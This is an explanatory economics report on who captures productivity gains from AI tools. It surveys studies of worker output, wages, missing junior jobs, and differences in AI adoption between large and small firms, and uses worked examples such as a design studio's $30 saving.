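# Who captures the productivity gains from AI tools: incumbents or small entrants

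## What a productivity gain is and who can claim a share of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools, such as chatbots that draft text and assistants that write computer code, let people and firms produce more or better output from the same inputs, or the same output from fewer inputs. Economists call this a productivity gain. To capture a gain is to keep a share of its monetary value, whether as profit, pay, a lower purchase price or a fee.

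Debates about who gains from AI often compare two kinds of firm: incumbents, which are established in a market and usually have customers, data and staff in place, and entrants, which are new to it. Cheap AI might let five people with a subscription do what once took a department, which would favour entrants. It might equally make the firms that already have the customers more profitable and leave everyone else where they were. Forecasts of AI-led growth do not show which will happen. Tholen and Westwood (2026), in *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem*, argue that talk of productivity hides the question of who benefits, which ought to come first.

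### From the task to the firm to the economy

The OECD defines productivity as the volume of output divided by the volume of inputs. This is easy to calculate for a single task, for example as support tickets closed per hour worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), task-level gains from AI usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

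A firm's productivity is its total output relative to all the labour and capital it uses, so a large gain on one task can be a much smaller gain for the whole firm. If drafting takes up a tenth of staff hours and AI halves that time, the firm saves 5% of its hours. The gain also depends on what people do with the time they save. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found, in a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, that 85% of chatbot users moved the time they saved into other job tasks, which may or may not be worth as much to the employer. Delays at later steps also limit the gain. A design studio that drafts a brochure in an afternoon instead of two days still waits a week for the client to approve it.

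In a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested how much the organisation of work matters. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that every firm received AI credits and technical training, and a randomly chosen group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their production around AI. That group found 44% more uses for the tools and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that even if models keep improving on technically difficult tasks, productivity gains may stay limited unless the organisational side of the work improves too. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that deeper adoption among these large listed companies does not uniformly go with higher revenue per employee.

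Statisticians usually measure a whole economy's productivity as labour productivity, which is gross domestic product per hour worked, or as multifactor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Economists who want to predict AI's effect often multiply three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can take on, the average gain on those tasks, and labour's share of costs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts these at 19.9%, 175.1% and 57%, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu used the same formula with more cautious inputs and got 0.66% at most. Because these estimates differ about thirtyfold, the formula is best read as a way of laying out assumptions. It also holds the mix of tasks fixed and leaves out any resulting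 changes in prices, wages and demand.

Gains to individual firms can also cancel out across the economy. If one studio wins a client from another, its sales rise but total sales do not. Firms also pay for training and reorganisation before they see results, so measured productivity may stall or dip first, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Some effect of AI may now be showing. Fleming's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that US productivity outside farming grew by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) describes slightly earlier figures as tentative signs of AI at work, but also lists other possible causes, including the rush to digital tools during the pandemic.

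### The six claimants

A firm's revenue equals the sum of its payments to everyone with a claim on it, counting profit as the payment to owners. Marvin Lieberman, Roberto Garcia-Castro and Natarajan Balasubramanian turned that identity into a method for tracing who receives a productivity gain, and applied it to seven large US airlines over three decades from 1980. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Broader Measure of Value Creation at Corporations* reports their estimate that 83% of the added value went to passengers, 10% to suppliers of fuel and other inputs, 7% to employees, and less than 1% to shareholders and other providers of capital. Deregulation had let in many new rivals, and fares fell.

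Other industries divide the gains differently. Jean-Philippe Boussemart, Hervé Leleu and Edward Mensah studied 63 US industries from 1987 to 2012 using surplus accounting, a related French technique that separates changes in quantities from changes in prices and pay. IÉSEG's *Who profits from productivity gains?* reports that 49% of the gains went to employees, 39% to profits and 12% to suppliers. The researchers also found that an industry's pay had little to do with its own productivity and moved more with the general economic cycle, so workers in fast-improving industries could not count on larger raises.

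Workers can take their share of a productivity gain from AI as higher pay or shorter hours, and the firm's owners can take theirs as profit. Customers gain when prices fall or quality rises. Model suppliers, which train AI models and sell access to them, charge fees, as do the cloud companies whose data centres run the models. Platforms, meaning the marketplaces, app stores and search services through which other firms reach customers, collect commissions and sell advertising. The state taxes most of the others. Some companies hold several of these positions. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points to technology groups that supply infrastructure, develop models, invest in AI firms and compete with their own customers.

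### A $30 saving, line by line

Suppose a small design studio finds its clients through an online marketplace. The studio spends $100 on a typical job and charges $120. AI then cuts that cost by $30.

| | Before AI | With AI | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the job | $120 | $110 | Client, $10 |
| Cost on the old terms | $100 | $70 | |
| AI subscription | $0 | $2 | AI supplier, $2 |
| Extra marketplace charges | $0 | $5 | Platform, $5 |
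| Extra pay | $0 | $3 | Staff, $3 |
| Left for the owner | $20 | $30 | Owner, $10 |

Tax has no separate line because it comes out of the amounts on the other lines. At a 20% tax on profit, the state would take $2 of the owner's extra $10.

The $30 becomes cash only if the studio fills the freed hours with other paid work or stops paying for them. If it stops paying for them, someone loses wages, and the $3 goes to the people who still work there.

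The AI supplier gets only $2 because the studio could switch to another model next month. Its share would grow if the studio came to rely on one supplier's product. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns of this case, in which smaller firms depend on licence terms that limit their margins.

The platform's extra $5 must come from a higher commission rate or from advertising, since a fixed percentage commission would bring in less as the price falls. Perhaps studios are paying more because every studio on the site now has savings to spend on competing for the same clients. A studio whose clients contact it directly would avoid most of that charge.

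The staff's share depends on their other job options. If a rival would pay more for a designer who is good with the tools, the owner has to match the offer. If the tools make designers easier to replace, their $3 share could drop to zero, or their pay could fall.

The client's share, $10 here, depends mostly on competition from other studios. If they all have the same tool, they can undercut one another until the client gets most of the $30, but a studio that alone has the tool can keep charging $120. The owner gets whatever remains, and can keep it for long only by having something rivals cannot easily buy, such as a reputation or a loyal client list (economists call these complementary assets). The state's share depends on tax rates and on who receives the gain, since a household that pays $10 less for a job has no extra income to tax.

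### Large, new, and AI-building firms

Whether the studio is an underdog depends on the comparison, and arguments about AI often treat three comparisons as one, including size and age. A family print shop that has traded for thirty years is a small incumbent, while a bank that a supermarket chain launches this year is an entrant that may be large from its first day. Size and age can also be related to AI use in opposite ways. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms were more likely to use AI, while older firms were less likely to.

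The remaining comparison is between firms that use AI and firms that build it. Most firms, whatever their size, are users. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives at US companies for *AI, productivity, and work*. They found that subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at those with more than 500 employees, and they liken this spending to renting capital from upstream suppliers.

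A user can still do something its competitors cannot. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consulting and accounting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of KPMG's records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. KPMG trained no model, and SAP sells the same assistant to KPMG's competitors, but they do not have KPMG's records.

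### What the research designs can show

Most evidence on these questions comes from three kinds of study, and none of them covers all six claimants.

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by lottery who gets the tool. This makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the tool. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven such experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. One author worked for the platform. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3%, while tools for writing advertisements had no detectable effect. Four successful tools together added about $5 per consumer a year.

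That $5 is an increase in sales, not profit, because it leaves out the cost of the AI and of making and shipping the extra goods. Sales and profit can even move in opposite directions, as they did at the studio, where takings per job fell from $120 to $110 while profit rose from $20 to $30. The retail experiments also kept prices the same for both groups, which made the test clean but meant that shoppers could not gain from lower prices. The experiments also could not show what happens once rival sites adopt the same tools. Fang and colleagues say that competition might then eliminate the gains.

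Researchers often can't assign AI tools by lottery, because workers and firms have already chosen whether to use them. They then turn to a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change over time among adopters and subtracts the change among similar people who did not adopt. In the Danish study, for example, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Once Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for that, they found no effect on earnings and could rule out an average effect above 2% two years after the launch. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel without chatbots, which nobody can check directly. It also misses anything that raises or lowers both groups' pay together.

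Makridis and Johnston try to measure some of those wider effects by comparing US sectors, state by state, according to their AI exposure, a measure of how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 10% more output by 2024 and a 4.8% larger wage bill. Wages make up roughly 60% of output, so workers received 0.6 × 4.8 ÷ 10, or about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Makridis and Johnston assign the other 71 cents to profit, although it may also include taxes and the cost of wear on equipment. The timing is a harder problem, because the effects begin in 2021, when few firms had generative AI. They credit early workplace tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but something else may have favoured computer-heavy sectors in those years.

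Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 about AI's effects at their own firms. They recruited the executives mostly through central banks and did not pay those in the American and British panels, since paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors. Most of the executives (89%) reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average forecast across all the executives was a 1.4% rise over the next three.

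Such answers are available long before official statistics, but they are judgements. The finance executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed estimated a larger effect of AI on productivity than their own figures for revenue and staff implied. The researchers suspect that revenue lags behind real improvements, but the executives may also be too optimistic. The four-country survey measures productivity as sales per employee, which leaves out whatever customers capture through lower prices. If the studio did the same number of jobs with the same staff at lower prices, its sales per employee would fall by 8%. The survey also leaves out new firms and firms yet to open, so it provides little evidence about entrants.

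## Which workers gain in output and which gain in pay

AI raises some workers' output more than others', and those whose output rises most are not always paid more. Researchers have measured effects on output far more often than effects on pay.

AI can narrow the gap between strong and weak workers. A model trained on the records of good workers can pass their methods on to everyone else. A new support agent can send a suggested reply like those the best agents write, without knowing why it works. The best agents gain little, since they would have written much the same reply themselves.

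AI can also widen the gap between stronger and weaker workers. Its output varies in quality, and the worker has to decide what to ask for, which answers to trust and how to use them. A worker who knows the job well will throw out a bad suggestion and build on a good one, while a weaker worker may act on both.

### Early experiments: weaker workers gained most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large US business software company and its subcontractors. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during chats, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

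With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months of experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months of experience who didn't. The most skilled agents barely got faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

Other results from the same firm suggest that the weaker agents were picking up the stronger agents' methods. Their messages became more like those of their better colleagues. When the software broke down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it arrived, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. The best agents also followed the suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a long-run risk in this, because if the best agents stop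 working out their own answers, later versions of the model will have fewer good answers to learn from.

Workers did not get that tool in random order, so the result is less secure than one from a randomised experiment. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports much the same pattern in a randomised test of a similar assistant at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. The fifth of agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings gained the most in ratings and had the largest estimated fall in chat time. The assistant made service faster and raised customer ratings, but it hardly changed how often customers had to seek help again.

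Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar narrowing in professional writing in 2023. According to Marciniak's summary of their experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised the assessed quality of the work by 18%. Participants who wrote worse at the start improved more.

The evidence from software is weaker. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. They tested the 2022–2023 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next lines of code as developers typed. Developers who took it up completed 26% more pull requests (finished pieces of work submitted for review) a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect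 could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

Only Microsoft supplied hiring dates. With Copilot, its newer developers raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and its longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%. Most of the differences between the two groups could be due to chance. Longer-serving developers were also more likely to try Copilot and then drop it, which may have lowered their measured gain. Two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

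In all of these studies, the worker had a fairly well-defined task and the tool offered a nearly finished answer. Borrowed methods should help most under those conditions.

### When the gain depends on judgement

Running a business is a much less well-defined task. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask business questions to a WhatsApp assistant powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, while the others received a standard business guide.

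On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on the owners' business performance, which the researchers measured by revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse than similar owners without the assistant. Cui and colleagues contrast this with their own findings.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Suppose a café owner asks the assistant how to earn more and gets four suggestions, each reasonable for some café: cut prices, advertise, open earlier, or buy a battery for power cuts. An owner who knows that power cuts stop her trading for two hours a day will buy the battery. One who hasn't worked out where she loses money may cut prices because that is easy, and earn less on every cup.

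This explanation is less certain than the result because the researchers randomly assigned the assistant but not the advice people followed, which they worked out afterwards. Struggling owners may also have recognised the better suggestions but lacked the money to carry them out.

A smaller study suggests that AI can narrow the gap between experts and non-experts in one part of a job but not in another. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes research at Harvard Business School in which 78 workers used AI for tasks outside their own expertise. With AI, everyone brainstormed about equally well, but people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than its experts at carrying out the work.

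### Experienced developers and coding agents

In 2022, Copilot completed the line of code a developer was writing. By late 2025, many developers were using agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing a feature, running the tests and fixing what fails. These developers spend more of their time deciding what to delegate and checking the results. That ought to favour people with good judgement, though the evidence so far is indirect.

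METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and their estimates of the effect were off by about 40 percentage points.

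A slowdown among experts fits the idea that AI helps mainly by passing on know-how. Someone who has worked on a project for years has little to learn from an AI suggestion but still has to read it. The trial had only 16 developers, though, and no beginners to compare them with.

The second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

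METR considers even these figures unreliable because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The missing people and tasks probably mean that the real speed-up was larger, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to what experienced developers can do with current tools.

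In a survey between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason may be that people use AI for things that are now quick but were never very important. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs one. If so, the gain in value depends partly on knowing which tasks are worth doing.

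People with more experience with AI tools reported larger gains in value. These are opinions from a largely self-selected group, since METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Current evidence suggests that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers when they can use its suggestion mostly unchanged, and widens it when they have to choose among suggestions. The direct evidence for narrowing is stronger, but most of it comes from tools that proposed one reply or a few lines of code at a time. Neither METR trial compared strong developers with weak ones, so it is still unclear whether agents widen the gap.

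### Why higher output may not raise pay

A Kenyan business owner keeps any extra earnings, while an employee's extra output goes first to the employer. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the early experiments do not show how workers, firms and consumers divide the surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for instance, had no data on wages.

An employer will pay a worker at most what the work is worth to it, and the worker won't accept less than another job would offer. Where pay falls between those limits depends on bargaining power. AI can raise the upper limit without changing the lower one.

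Suppose a support agent earns $20 an hour and resolves two issues an hour, each worth $12 to the employer. After wages, the employer keeps $4 of the $24. With AI, the agent resolves 30% more issues, or 2.6 an hour, worth $31.20. The employer now keeps $11.20 an hour before paying for the tool. It could afford a large raise, but it doesn't need to give one if the agent's best alternative is still another job at $20 an hour.

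Rival call centres that were short of staff might bid up pay, but the AI tool also lets agents with two months' experience perform like agents with six months'. Call centres can then hire from a much larger pool, so an agent's outside offers may get worse even as their output improves. The best agents have the most to lose, because their output hardly changes and their colleagues now have access to the skill that set them apart.

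It also matters whether workers keep the gain when they change employers. Agents who have learned better replies can use them in another job, as the results from the software breakdowns suggest, but they lose any part of the gain that depends on their old employer's tool.

Marciniak argues that collective bargaining can turn productivity gains into higher wages or shorter hours, while an employer that doesn't face this pressure may cut staff and keep the surplus. When workers can bargain, the result may depend on whether they know about the gain, since an employer usually knows more about output per hour than its staff do.

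### What has happened to pay

The best data on individual workers come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard matched survey answers to official pay records. They found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), estimated that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time and that only 3% to 7% of this gain went into their pay. A 5% share would raise pay by 0.15%, or $75 a year for someone earning $50,000.

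An effect that small would not show up in the data. But if the whole 3% had reached workers' pay, the researchers should have seen it, because they could rule out an average effect above 2%. So either employers kept most of the gain, or the time saved was worth less than it seemed. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) favours a version of the second explanation, in which firms are still reorganising tasks, managing quality and dealing with exceptions.

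The Danish comparison would miss a fall in pay across a whole occupation. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo Global Management looked for such a change. They used records of what people do with the AI model Claude to sort 321 US occupations by actual AI use. After 2023, real wage growth in the high-use occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others. They found no effect on employment.

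Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That would be 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000, so the estimate seems to describe how far pay fell behind rather than a small dip in its growth rate. Low earners lost the most. The bottom quarter of the wage distribution lost 10.7% and service workers lost 24.3%, while top earners showed no significant change.

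They conclude that firms are capturing AI's gains by holding down wages instead of cutting jobs. Steady employment with weaker pay fits that explanation, but it could have other causes. US employers raised low wages unusually fast during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and some of the later slowdown may have come from the end of that shortage. A 24.3% loss for service workers is also very large for a technology that most of them had used only briefly, if at all. The result justifies a closer look at pay by occupation, but it does not overturn the Danish finding.

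The effect on pay is easier to see among freelancers, because they renegotiate their price with every job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied how freelancers fared after the release of ChatGPT and of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Marciniak reports that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to these tools lost both work and earnings. A strong record of past jobs did not protect them, and some of the best freelancers may have lost disproportionately.

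That last result makes sense if AI narrows skill gaps. A client who once paid extra for an excellent copywriter may find that a cheaper one with ChatGPT is good enough, or may write the text without hiring anyone. Either way, the client captures the gain immediately by paying less. An employee in the same occupation has a contract and perhaps a notice period, which delay the change. The freelance results may therefore be an early sign of what employees will face, or they may show only how exposed people are when they sell one task at a time.

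### The missing junior jobs

Employers can also cut labour costs by hiring fewer people. This would affect beginners first, because their work is often drafting, checking and answering routine questions, all tasks chatbots do well.

Three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, looked for such an effect in US payroll records. The first version of their study, in August 2025, estimated a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) attributes the pattern to employers hiring fewer young workers rather than firing more of them.

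*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit, provides a broader count. It compares actual employment with the level expected if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million expected from the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

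Several facts suggest that AI contributed to the losses. They are in office work, which current models do best. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021–2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. A general hiring slump should have lowered the share in both. The Stanford comparison also makes higher interest rates alone a less likely explanation, since they would affect a firm's older and younger staff together.

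The timing fits AI less well as an explanation. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had changed how they worked. Interest rates had been rising since 2022, and many office employers had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers name both as possible contributors. If firms had hired too many junior programmers in particular, comparing workers within each firm would not remove the effect of overhiring, because the cutbacks would fall on the same young workers.

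The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its pre-pandemic pace. Edlich and Slok found no fall in employment in high-use occupations, and most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed around the start of 2026 said AI had not yet affected productivity at their firms. Firms might still stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, but then the missing jobs would reflect that expectation more than any productivity gain already made.

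*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the main partners of RAISE US, the nonprofit behind the count. These ties don't make the count wrong, and the researchers are open about other causes, but an organisation set up to help workers adapt to AI has some reason to look for AI's effects.

AI probably accounts for part of the drop in junior hiring. The best evidence comes from entry-level postings and occupations exposed to AI, but nobody has shown how much of the 1.5 million AI explains. Interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom explain the start of the decline better than they explain a gap that remains more than three years later.

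These findings can be consistent with the early experiments, in which beginners gained the most. Those experiments compared beginners who had AI with beginners who did not, whereas an employer deciding whether to hire compares a beginner using AI with an experienced worker using AI, or with an AI agent that needs no beginner. So even if AI makes new workers 30% more productive, firms may not want more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in their call-centre study that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by building systems that replace them.

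Slower hiring also weakens the bargaining position of people who already have jobs, because they get fewer offers from elsewhere. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues for this reason that full employment should come before cash payments to people who lose work. In an essay that Irwin and Brown quote, he proposes spending revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, which would give workers in other fields another option when they ask for a raise.

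## How adoption and gains differ between large and small firms

An AI subscription alone rarely makes a firm more productive. In almost every survey, large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, but it is much less certain whether they also gain more from it.

### From a subscription to a gain

A wholesaler of any size can buy a chatbot subscription to answer customers who ask where their order is. But it also has to work out that delivery questions are a good use for AI, and connect the chatbot to its order records so that the replies are accurate. It then has to change how its staff work, for example by deciding which replies can go out unchecked, and train them in the new process.

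Finding a use for an AI tool and connecting it to the firm's data cost roughly the same for a firm of ten workers as for a firm of a thousand. Suppose the connection costs $20,000 and the tool then saves $500 worth of time per worker each year. The firm of ten saves $5,000 a year and recovers its money in four years, while the firm of a thousand saves $500,000 a year and recovers it in about two weeks. The small firm may sensibly skip the connection and paste order details into a chatbot by hand, which costs nothing to set up but saves less time.

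Many small British firms seem to have chosen off-the-shelf AI tools over custom systems. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) analysed 672 responses to a British Chambers of Commerce survey in early 2026, mostly from firms with up to 250 staff. It found that 54% of firms used AI, but only about one in ten had a system built for their own operations. Those firms were about three times as likely to have restructured jobs as firms using off-the-shelf tools. About a fifth of them said AI had reduced their staff, compared with 3% of firms using only off-the-shelf tools. These figures are rough because only 65 firms had a system of their own.

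Firms also find it harder to identify good uses for AI when doing so is nobody's job. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report a European Central Bank survey of about 5,000 firms in December 2025. Among firms that used AI little or not at all, the most common barrier was a lack of AI skills. Micro firms (those with fewer than ten staff) and small firms were more likely than larger ones to say that AI was not useful to them. That may well be true for a roofer, but some owners may not have had time to look for uses.

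US spending figures also fit the idea that AI costs small firms more per worker. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, or $357 per employee. The median larger firm expected to spend $300,000, or $258 per employee.

But changing routines and training people can get harder as a firm grows. The owner of a ten-person wholesaler can agree a new routine with the staff in an afternoon. In a large company, the IT department may have to connect the tool to several old systems, lawyers have to approve the use of customer data, and managers have to decide who is responsible for a wrong reply. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists training needs and company policies that delay or restrict AI among the reasons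 for uneven adoption. In the Chambers of Commerce survey, medium-sized firms were not noticeably more likely than micro firms to use AI already, but were more likely to say they intended to. Bharier and colleagues take this as a sign that medium-sized firms need longer to plan.

These internal costs may explain a pattern among the largest US listed companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports that companies in the early stages of integrating AI were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while those that had embedded it deeply were about 6% more profitable. That would fit the J-curve, in which costs come before results. But profitable companies can also better afford to embed AI deeply, so the 6% does not measure how much AI added to their profits.

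### How many firms use AI

The official US figures come from a survey that asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate at 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% for those with four or fewer. For Britain, *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) reports rates of 44% for large firms and 26% for firms with fewer than 50 staff, based on official survey data for 2025.

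*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of about 12,000 firms across the European Union. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a much wider gap by counting a firm as an adopter if at least one of its job adverts mentions AI.

| Source | Place and period | Small firms | Large firms | What counts as use |
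|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US, to May 2026 | Under 20% (up to 4 staff) | 37% (250 or more) | Any business function, past two weeks |
| Poquiz and Nguyen | UK, 2025 | 26% (under 50) | 44% (250 or more) | Firm reports using AI |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro area, December 2025 | 60% (under 10) | 87% (250 or more) | Any use, including pilots |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU, survey years to 2024 | 24% (10 to 49) | 45% (over 250) | Big data analytics and AI in operations |
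| Indeed Hiring Lab | US, 2025 | 1.3% (smallest third by number of adverts) | 49.9% (top 1%) | At least one job advert mentions AI |

In the four surveys, large firms are roughly one and a half to two times as likely as small ones to use AI, and in the job adverts they are almost forty times as likely.

The four-country executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues points in the same direction. It found that 69% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was writing text with language models, at 41% of firms. Adoption can also involve very little use. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

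Only 7% to 8% of euro-area firms called their use of AI "significant", and the share was about the same for micro firms as for large ones. This suggests that large firms' lead in adoption consists mainly of occasional and moderate use, although significant use may be much simpler at a micro firm than at a large one.

### How the counts miss small firms

US estimates of AI use over the same few weeks range from 18% to 78%. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) attributes much of the difference to what each survey counts. The Census Bureau's 18% is the share of firms that use AI, while the 78%, from the US part of a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, is the share of the labour force that works at a firm using AI.

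The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of workers employed at those firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms and employ 56% of workers. If all of them and no other firms used AI, the adoption rate would be 0.9% when counted by firm and 56% when weighted by employment. An employment-weighted headline rate is therefore a poor measure of adoption among small businesses, even if the survey included many of them.

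The wording of the survey question can also change the measured gap in AI adoption between large and small firms. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Allen found that firms with fewer than 50 employees, 50 to 99 and 100 to 249 reported similar rates of use on that question. The gap between size groups became clearer once the Bureau asked about "any of its business functions". A large firm has personnel, legal and marketing departments, and it can answer yes if any one of them uses AI.

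Chance matters even more with job adverts. Suppose each advert has a 1% chance of mentioning AI, whatever the size of the firm. A firm that posts one advert then has a 1% chance of counting as an adopter, while a firm that posts 100 has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Some of the fortyfold gap would therefore appear even if small firms were just as interested in AI. Small firms that use AI also rarely hire a specialist to install it, so they may have no reason to mention it in an advert.

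Patents and company websites can also miss small firms that use AI. *Identifying and characterising AI adopters*, an OECD study of the United Kingdom, combined intellectual property records, websites and job adverts, and found that adopters were larger than other firms and tended to be highly productive. This is a reasonable way to find companies that build AI or advertise their use of it, but a café that plans its menus with ChatGPT files no patent and probably doesn't mention the tool online.

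Suppliers' records show actual use, but only of the products they cover. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's centrally administered version for organisations, to the finances of US listed companies. The 417 companies that used it were larger and more valuable than the 11,784 that did not, and spent more intensively on research and on selling and administration. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors.

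The study leaves out personal accounts and OpenAI's other subscription plans, which a small firm would be more likely to buy. The firms classed as non-users may also have bought AI from another supplier. The study is good evidence about which listed companies buy a particular corporate product, but it does not include unlisted small businesses.

Even asking a firm directly whether it uses AI can miss use by its staff. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026 that asked about firms and their workers separately. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks. So at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but did not report using it in a business function. In a small business, for example, a bookkeeper might use a free chatbot account.

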